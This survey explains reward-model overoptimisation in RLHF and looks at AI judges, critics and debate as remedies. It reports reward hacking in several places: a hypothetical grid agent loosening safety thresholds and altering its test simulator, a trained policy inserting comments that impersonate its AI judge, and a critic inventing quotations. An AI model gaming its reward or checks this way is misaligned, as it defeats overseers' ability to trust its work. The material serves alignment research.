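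In RLHF, overoptimisation means that the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern restated it in general terms in 1997.

### Why the highest scores mislead

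Suppose each output's score is its true reward plus a random error. The outputs with the highest scores will tend to be good, but they will also tend to have lucky errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where both quantities are normally distributed. If both average zero, an output with score s has an expected true reward of

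$$s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

When the true reward and the reward model's error have equal variance, half of any apparent gain is real. If each has a standard deviation of 1, picking the best of 16 outputs raises the average score by about 2.5 and the true reward by about 1.25. A higher score still means a better output on average, so random error of this kind can't explain why true reward eventually falls.

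For hard optimisation to make answers worse, the policy has to move to outputs where the score no longer tracks quality. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, even at lengths no rater ever saw. In other experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

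Even at familiar lengths, a policy can earn a higher score by padding its answers without making them more informative. A capable enough policy might also manipulate the reward model on purpose. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warn that their results may not apply to systems that can.

### How true reward rises and then falls

Tracking true reward throughout training would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, with the higher-scoring response in each pair marked as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels, and optimised a policy against each proxy while recording the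 true reward.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. The gain in true reward closely followed one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here α describes how quickly true reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's flaws then reduce it. Both depend on the reward model and the method. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The table gives an example for best-of-n sampling, using the invented values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2.

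| Outputs to choose from (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few samples, and the decline after the peak is slow. With best-of-n sampling, the whole gain is gone when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and this ratio is always the same. With reinforcement learning, the ratio is about seven. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they then tested it up to n = 60,000.

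Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same true reward, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted true reward against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak there.

Larger reward models gave higher peaks in true reward, because β fell smoothly as they grew. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. The larger of the two policies tested did not overoptimise more. It had 6 billion parameters and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy because it started out better, but true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

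The simulated rater is this experiment's main weakness. It is a language model that outputs a score, so its judgements may resemble the proxies' more than a person's would. The experiment also treats the rater's judgements as correct by definition, so the curves measure how far a reward model departs from its labels, but not any gap between those labels and what people want.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

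In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether over-optimisation also affects DPO, which never uses a reward model to score unfamiliar outputs. They also tested IPO and SLiC, two related methods that use the same data with different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven settings of the KL penalty for each. GPT-4 judged the results against the dataset's own summaries.

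All three methods overoptimised. Summaries improved and then got worse as the models moved further from their starting point. With a weak KL penalty, the best results often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO hardly deteriorated. Correcting for length changed the shape of the trade-off but didn't prevent the decline.

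This probably happens because the DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses in the data. Many policies fit those comparisons equally well but can differ widely in what else they write. Rafailov and colleagues found that a DPO model's accuracy at ranking pairs had little or no relation to the quality of its summaries, so a developer who watches only the training statistics won't see when quality starts to decline.

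Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, which has the same form as the best-of-n formula. The hump is therefore better established than its exact shape. The judge was another language model, with its own biases.

### How much more data helps

A reward model trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimisation, but Gao's team found no clean rule for how much more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model of the problem. Suppose the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a policy limited to K nats of KL divergence and trained on M comparisons, the average gain in true reward is at most

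$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The number p is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to the prompt at hand. It represents how useful comparisons made for one prompt are for another. If p is tiny, almost all of the data is about something else.

The bound combines two limits, and the one from K arises because excellent responses are rare. In a normal distribution, the share of responses at least z standard deviations above average is roughly e^(−z²/2), so concentrating the policy on them takes about z²/2 nats. K nats therefore allow a gain of about √(2K) standard deviations. The proof makes this exact by using a standard inequality to show that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, then choosing the t that minimises this expression.

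M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At most, a policy can pick the best of the relevant responses, and the best of N independent draws from a normal distribution is at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average.

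With p = 0.001, a dataset of 300,000 comparisons includes about 600 relevant responses, which puts the ceiling at about 3.6σ. Ten times as much data raises it only to 4.2σ. The formula also gives the amount of optimisation to use, which is about 6.4 nats for the smaller dataset (roughly best-of-1,600 sampling) and about 8.7 nats for the larger one. Optimising less gives up some of the possible gain, and optimising more adds risk with no prospect of benefit.

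In this model, a policy that made ideal use of the comparisons would level off at the ceiling instead of getting worse. The decline in Gao's curves must therefore come from errors in what the reward models learn from their data. Better training could in principle reduce these errors, but it would not remove the ceiling.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated rater. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then measured the highest true reward each could reach on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 responses to choose from. When the simulated rater made no errors, a curve based on √(log M) explained 97–99% of the variation in that peak. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n sampling, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line.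 When random noise changed about a third of the labels, the √(log M) curve still explained around 95–96%.

This is strong evidence that returns on data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A curve based on log M without the square root fitted the smallest proxy about equally well. The researchers let the height and slope of each curve vary freely, so they tested its shape but not the predicted ceiling. They used best-of-n sampling and reweighted existing samples, without reinforcement learning or human raters.

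The theory also makes the unrealistic assumption that rewards are independent, so learning about one response gives no information about a nearly identical one. Real reward models are useful because they generalise, so they could exceed the ceiling. Those in the experiment did generalise to new prompts, but their gains still grew very slowly with more data.

### Is any proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward.

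They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

That last condition is essential. Suppose the robot can also act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 from the proxy and is truly worth 0.5. Always cleaning the kitchen earns nothing from the proxy but is truly worth 1, so the proxy now ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues proved that when every random policy is available, any proxy can be hacked in this way unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or, trivially, one of the two rewards is constant. The result covers language models because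 they choose their words at random. The researchers conclude that it may be best to treat learned rewards as aids to training rather than as goals to maximise.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an unhackable proxy is conservative. A proxy fails if it misranks two policies, even if the error is slight and training would never come near either policy. They proved that useful unhackable proxies always exist when the set of policies is finite.

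*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, offers a less strict definition of reward hacking. A proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and reward hacking occurs only if the optimised policy earns less true reward than that base policy. In the best-of-n example above, true reward peaks at 147 samples, but reward hacking by this definition doesn't begin until 24 million. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a proof that its method for correcting a proxy avoids reward hacking in this sense. This guarantees only that the optimised policy does no worse than the base policy, which is modest for an expensive training run.

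### When low average error is not enough

Even when a reward model has a low error on test data, it is hard to guarantee that it is safe to optimise. Lukas Fluri and colleagues explain, in their summary of a paper presented at the ICML conference in 2025, that the error is an average over the data, and a policy can concentrate on outputs that contribute almost nothing to that average.

Their example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The chatbot could phrase a harmful answer in countless ways, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji. Most of these are absent from the training data, so a reward model could score one of them far too highly with hardly any effect on its measured error.

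The KL penalty helps little here, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an odd style makes up one in a million of the starting policy's responses, and the reward model overrates it by 5 points. This adds only 0.000005 to the average error on the starting policy's responses. If all other responses score the same and the penalty's strength is 0.1, the ideal policy would use the odd style half the time with an advantage of just 1.4 points, and almost always with an advantage of 5.

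Fluri and colleagues proved that low error guarantees a good policy if the data include every possible situation and the error is small enough. But the permitted error shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest situation, so it is too small to achieve for language. They also proved that some problems have no safe dataset. If designers tolerate an average error of 1% and there are 100 completely different ways to behave badly, at least one of them must make up 1% or less of the data, so a reward model could be entirely wrong about it and still stay within the limit.

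One theorem about RLHF covers the case where the comparisons are sampled from the starting policy and training includes a KL penalty. If every prompt has some bad response that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to write, no fixed level of reward model accuracy on those comparisons guarantees a good result. This condition probably holds in practice, because language models give most responses a tiny probability.

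These worst-case results prove that a dangerous reward model could fit the data, not that training is likely to produce one. Fluri and colleagues call them weak evidence that current methods are unready for high-stakes use. Reinforcement learning also has to generate a response before it can reinforce it, and a one-in-a-million response may never come up. Users who deliberately search for a chatbot's weak points don't have this limitation, which may be why jailbreaks are so hard to eliminate.

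### Extreme errors and the KL penalty

How well a KL penalty works also depends on how large the reward model's rarest errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes between light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially as they get larger, and heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly. Human heights, for example, are light-tailed, while financial returns are heavy-tailed.

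If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an enormous proxy reward while barely changing. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that raises their frequency to 1% gains at least 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only about 0.15 nats. If it instead produces errors above 10,000 in 0.1% of its outputs, it gains just as much with a divergence of 0.02 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence, yet are no better than the starting policy. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

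Seeking out large errors in the reward model fails when the errors are light-tailed, because larger errors become rare so quickly that favouring them incurs too large a KL penalty. If the errors are also independent of true reward, and true reward is unbounded, then weakening the KL penalty raises true reward indefinitely.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case applies. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger model overrated. If 1% of a policy's responses were the best text they found, the policy would gain less than 0.03 points while moving more than 13 nats from its starting point. They could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, but catastrophic Goodhart seems unlikely with reward models like these.

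Gao's experiments found a clear decline, although the light-tailed theorem seems to imply that such reward models are safe to optimise. Kwa and colleagues think the theorem's assumption of independence probably did not hold, since outputs with large errors may also tend to be bad. In one of their examples, the errors average zero at every level of quality, but the reward model makes mistakes only on mediocre outputs. The highest scores then go to mediocre outputs with large errors in their favour, and selecting for them brings no lasting improvement. The shape of the error distribution therefore matters less than which outputs have the errors, which nobody has measured well.

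A bounded reward would prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but it can cause other problems. For example, a stock-trading agent with bounded rewards would receive about the same penalty for a huge loss as for an even larger one.

### Fixed objectives and highly capable agents

Most known cases of reward hacking have done little damage. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when it would become catastrophic. The paper considers an agent that knows its environment well and maximises a fixed proxy, which scores only outcomes and not the actions that lead to them.

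One example is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. It is rewarded for reducing outages and passing safety simulations. Most outages happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent acting at random couldn't write code that anyone would accept.

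Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to be safe. It is the product of roughly the information needed to identify a safe outcome and 1/p, where p is now the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried. Most specific outcomes turn out to be impossible, so the proxy has to rank a great many safe alternatives.

Suppose the maximum reward is 1, any reward below 0.5 is a catastrophe, and maximising an arbitrary objective would yield about 0.001. The first number is then about 4 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being possible, a safe proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A choice between two responses provides at most one bit, so comparisons alone would require at least 4 billion choices.

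The conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The theorem assumes that pursuing an arbitrary objective with great skill would be far worse than doing nothing useful, which Marklund and colleagues support only informally. It also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the reward of one outcome gives no information about another. They relax this by grouping outcomes into classes with equal rewards, and argue that each class might be as hard to attain as a single outcome. But if a broad class of safe outcomes is easy to reach and recognise, such as leaving the grid as it is, the minimum information needed falls to a few bits. A reward model built on a language model also already has a great deal of information about human preferences from ordinary text, which counts towards the total.

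Marklund and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a designer can supply, some combination of proxy and limit on optimisation does better than an untrained policy. This fits the rising part of Gao's curves. The proof doesn't establish where the limit lies or how large the benefit is, and limiting the agent also limits its usefulness.

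### How well the remedies work

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. The proxy score doesn't show when true reward starts to fall, so someone has to measure true reward during training, which usually means paying people for new evaluations. Aouad's formula could help predict when to stop, but nobody knows the value of p for a real dataset.

A KL penalty seems to add little beyond what early stopping achieves. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty made training settle sooner, which had much the same effect as stopping early. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance without measurably improving true reward. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

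*Pessimism* means lowering the score of any output that the reward model is likely to misjudge. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary responses to primary-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. The network's prediction error is larger for unusual responses, so they subtracted it from the score. They then used best-of-n sampling on new GSM8K problems, harder maths problems from MATH-500, and varied reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

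| How the answer was chosen | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score out of 512 | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Highest score, with the best n up to 512 | 79.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Highest score minus prediction error, out of 512 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Lowest prediction error, out of 512 | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The second row shows what perfect early stopping would achieve. Pessimism beat it by about two points on GSM8K but did worse on the two kinds of problem that the small network hadn't trained on. On those, ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most ordinary response worked best. The experiment is good evidence that pessimism limits the damage from an unreliable reward model. It is less clear whether pessimism helps when the reward model is reliable, because it could also penalise unusually good answers for being unusual.

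An *ensemble* is a group of separately trained reward models whose disagreement serves as a warning. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine their scores: the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose three reward models score one response 4, 4 and 1, and all score a second response 2.5. Averaging ranks the first response higher, by 3 to 2.5. Taking the lowest score ranks the second higher, by 2.5 to 1, and so does subtracting a large enough penalty for disagreement. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule to DPO, using the scores implied by several trained policies.

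Ensembles of reward models help only against mistakes that their members don't all share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that cautious ways of combining scores can reduce overoptimisation substantially, especially when the labels are noisy. Ensembles work better when their members come from separate pretraining runs than when they start from one pretrained model, which is consistent with reward models inheriting biases from pretraining. Even then, all the members sometimes make the same mistake, and the policy can still exploit it. For example, if every reward model learned from the same raters that confident answers are better, they will all favour confident answers, and comparing their scores won't reveal the mistake.

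Collecting fresh comparisons during training helps more, because it gives the reward model data on the outputs the policy has begun to produce. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning rather than measuring it. If a policy covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, true reward rises by an extra βd log k. At the point where a single reward model would reach its peak, four stages would give about 2.4 times the gain. The estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances add up, and it must fail if the stages become too short.

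Other evidence supports this. In the early Pong experiment, collecting new comparisons during training prevented the strange behaviour that appeared when the researchers collected all the labels at the start. Raheja and Pochhi describe a theorem about the data a method needs to be sure of finding the best policy. Methods such as DPO, which learn from a fixed dataset, need data covering whatever any policy might write, while a method that samples new outputs as it trains needs data covering only what the best policy would write. Marklund and colleagues also see continually updating the objective as a possible solution, since their theorem applies only to an objective fixed in advance.

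It is hard to choose which new outputs to label. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2022 experiment in which picking the examples that an ensemble disagreed about worked no better than picking at random. New comparisons also correct the reward model only where it differs from its raters. In Gao's calculation the rater is never wrong, but real raters judge outputs that training has made more persuasive and perhaps harder to check. If those outputs fool the raters too, the next reward model will learn the same mistake from each new round of labels.

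## Can AI judges or AI-assisted people give better feedback?

Comparing new outputs can fix a reward model only if raters can tell which output is better. When they can't, designers can have an AI model judge the outputs or give the raters an AI assistant. They can also train a strong model on the unreliable labels and hope it becomes more accurate than the labels themselves.

### Constitutional AI

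In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot at Anthropic to be harmless without any human labels of harm. They instead wrote 16 short principles, the "constitution", and used them in two stages.

The first stage produces examples for a model to imitate:

1. A model that RLHF has made helpful, but not harmless, answers a prompt that tries to draw out bad behaviour. In one example, a user asks how to hack a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app.
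2. The model criticises its own answer in light of a randomly chosen principle. Here it writes that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the answer to fix the problem. Steps 2 and 3 happen four times, with a new random principle each time.
4. A fresh pretrained model learns to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

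In the second stage, an AI model does the rating. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each of about 183,000 prompts. A feedback model takes both answers and a principle as input, such as to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities it assigns to the two answers become the label. An ordinary reward model learns from these labels and from about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, and reinforcement learning proceeds as in RLHF.

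The researchers also let the feedback model reason before it answered. Its probabilities were then close to 0% or 100% for nearly every choice, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 99% label corresponds to a score gap of 4.6, while a 60% label corresponds to a gap of 0.4.

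Crowdworkers judged the final model less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm. The final model almost never dodged a sensitive question, and it explained its objections to requests. But the comparison was somewhat uneven. The people who supplied the human labels simply chose the less harmful answer, which probably rewarded evasive refusals, while the crowdworkers who compared the final models had instructions to prefer answers that gave reasons. Better instructions for the original raters might have narrowed the gap.

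The clearest advantage of a constitution is that people can read and change it, whereas nobody can make sense of tens of thousands of separate labels. For example, when too much training made the model harsh or led it to tell users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for", the researchers reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve. The model's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models rewrote their answers almost as well without them.

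### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric specifies what a good answer to a particular question should contain, which a principle that covers every prompt can do only in general terms. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), language models read reference answers to questions in medicine and science, then wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question and labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

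An AI judge can then decide whether each criterion holds. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula for combining these verdicts. If criterion k has weight w_k, and g_k is 1 when the judge finds that it holds and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for the right diagnosis, 3 for saying when to seek urgent care, and 2 for not recommending a drug to which the patient is allergic. An answer that has the right diagnosis and avoids the drug but omits urgent care scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. An answer that covers both points but recommends the drug scores (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8. Even though the judge applied the rubric correctly, training would favour the dangerous answer because the weights are wrong, though anyone who reads the rubric can find the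 error.

Rubric scoring is also cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small 50-step training run in which the AI judge cost about $12. The average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the data, then fell. Scores from a different AI judge suggested a similar improvement but were inconclusive.

### How often AI judges agree with people

AI judges often agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found that AI judges' agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with theirs, compared with 0.57 between the experts. The model agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another on only one quality, the soundness of the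 ideas, which was also the quality the experts agreed on least.

These figures depend heavily on which people the judge is compared with. One judge in the healthcare review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Each group's combined ratings were reliable, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random but seem to have been judging something different from the experts.

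How well AI judges agree with people can also depend on who wrote the answers. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini passed a statistical test for replacing a human reviewer on answers written by people, but failed on answers written by language models, where the researchers compared its grades with one expert's. This is a concern for training, where an AI judge grades only model-written answers.

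It also matters whether an AI judge tends to reject good answers or accept bad ones. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports 88.3% agreement between an AI judge and human raters on legal questions. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, but accepted only about 3% of those that people rejected. A strict judge withholds some deserved reward, which is usually less harmful than rewarding wrong answers.

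### Does an AI judge copy human errors?

An AI judge learns from human text and usually from human feedback, so it could inherit the mistakes designers hope to avoid. Narayanan's results suggest it doesn't simply imitate ordinary raters. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) also found that two open models agreed with experts far more than crowdworkers did on a summary's coherence, consistency and relevance. On fluency, both the models and the crowdworkers tended to disagree with the experts. But the researchers could predict the experts' fluency ratings fairly well from the models' internal activity, so the models had information about fluency that their scores didn't reflect.

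AI judges share some human weaknesses, such as a preference for longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measures these biases with pairs of answers that should tie. It tests for order bias by showing the judge the same answer twice. If the judge picks the first copy 60% of the time, the second 20% of the time and otherwise declares a tie, the bias score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. It tests for length bias by pairing an answer with an expanded version. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) ran similar tests on models that judge images as well as text, and found that length affected them more than order did.

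The models in that study also tended to score their own answers higher. This matters most when a model rewards its own outputs in a loop. Self-preference bias is hard to measure because a model may favour its own text simply for being better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) notes that judges can also favour particular model families.

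Designers can reduce some of these biases. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running each comparison in both orders and declaring a tie if the verdict changes. It also suggests trimming the longer answer until it is at most 20% longer than the shorter one, and giving the judge a reference answer. But these measures target known biases, and designers have no reference answer for the questions where they most need help.

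An AI judge doesn't get tired or careless, but it tends to repeat its errors, so a policy trained against it can exploit the same error thousands of times.

### Helping people find mistakes

An AI assistant can point out possible flaws and leave the verdict to a person. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues gave people AI-written criticisms of the answers they were evaluating. They found more flaws at every level of severity and rated the answers lower. Most of the extra flaws were minor. They edited only 15.3% of the AI criticisms they used. The AI had learned from criticisms written by the same group of people, so it mainly helped them do more consistently what they could already do.

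In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues used RLHF to train models at OpenAI to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. The models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless". The models also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a person to reject good code. People working with a model caught about as many real bugs as the model alone, with fewer false alarms.

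A designer has to count false alarms as well as missed errors. Suppose 10 of 100 programs have a bug, and an assistant flags 9 of them along with 18 sound programs. It has caught 90% of the bugs, but two-thirds of its warnings are false. A person who can check each warning still benefits, but one who trusts them all would reject 18 sound programs along with the 9 buggy ones.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people with structured AI assistance were no more accurate overall than people who simply consulted a capable model.

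### What debate assumes

In debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that are more knowledgeable than their judges. Exposing an opponent's mistakes helps a debater win, so the judge only has to evaluate the disputed points.

Debate works only if false claims are harder to defend than true ones against an equally capable opponent. The judge must also recognise a real flaw when a debater points it out, and not be swayed by presentation. If a wrong answer depends on a subtle error in a long argument, an honest debater may find the error but be unable to explain it to the judge.

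Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. Researchers often assign the answer, and the assigned answer is wrong half the time. This makes consultancy easy to beat, because a real adviser would normally argue for the answer it thought was right.

### Debate before human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier evidence on debate. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer questions about a long text. Later experiments found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. The benefit was less consistent when judges had the same information as the debaters. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful evidence rather than from better judgement.

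Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as "mirror life". Each person chose between two statements, then either read a debate between AIs or questioned an AI adviser, and chose again. The table shows the percentage of correct choices. In the voting conditions, the researchers combined the answers of several people who had read the same debate.

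| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Debate, with a group vote | 43.1 | 62.5 |
| Debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |

Debate corrected many mistaken beliefs, but individual judges were still right only 57.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The debate group also started out less accurate than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Discussing the debate with other people brought no further improvement. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy, since judges who were at least 85% confident afterwards were right 75% of the time.

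*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller benefit on claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

Persuasive style can distort the outcome of a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people debates about who had committed a crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used more jargon, longer arguments, logical fallacies or an early framing that it kept returning to. The side accusing the real culprit used these tactics in half of the altered debates, and the other side used them in the rest. On average, the tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

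The researchers kept only altered debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may contain weaker tricks. The study was also too small to show which tricks mattered. But debaters trained to win would have an incentive to find the most effective ones.

### Debate before AI judges

AI judges benefit less reliably from debate. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, though that change could have been due to chance.

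*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of the five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them.

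When the critic helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a single criticism may be enough. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, but designers can test both conditions before they rely on a critic.

These experiments did not train the debaters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested the effect of training them with rewards for winning. A Gemini model learned to solve maths problems while a smaller, fixed Gemini model judged each solution eight times. The reward was the share of votes that the answer was correct. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which was rewarded with the share of votes against the solution. The researchers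 knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress, except in a separate run that rewarded correct answers directly.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the ordinary AI judge and known answers. It made a bigger difference later in training. Without a critic, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The policy learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them less than a third of the way through training. Averaging eight votes didn't help, because the comments swayed most of them. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, so choosing when to stop training mattered less.

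The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments with no word limit, it wrote very long criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and errors. Letting the solver reply recovered much of the lost accuracy. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will normally teach models to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. They also describe a similar experiment by another team in which accuracy rose but the critic exploited the judge more.

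### Can a weak teacher train a stronger model?

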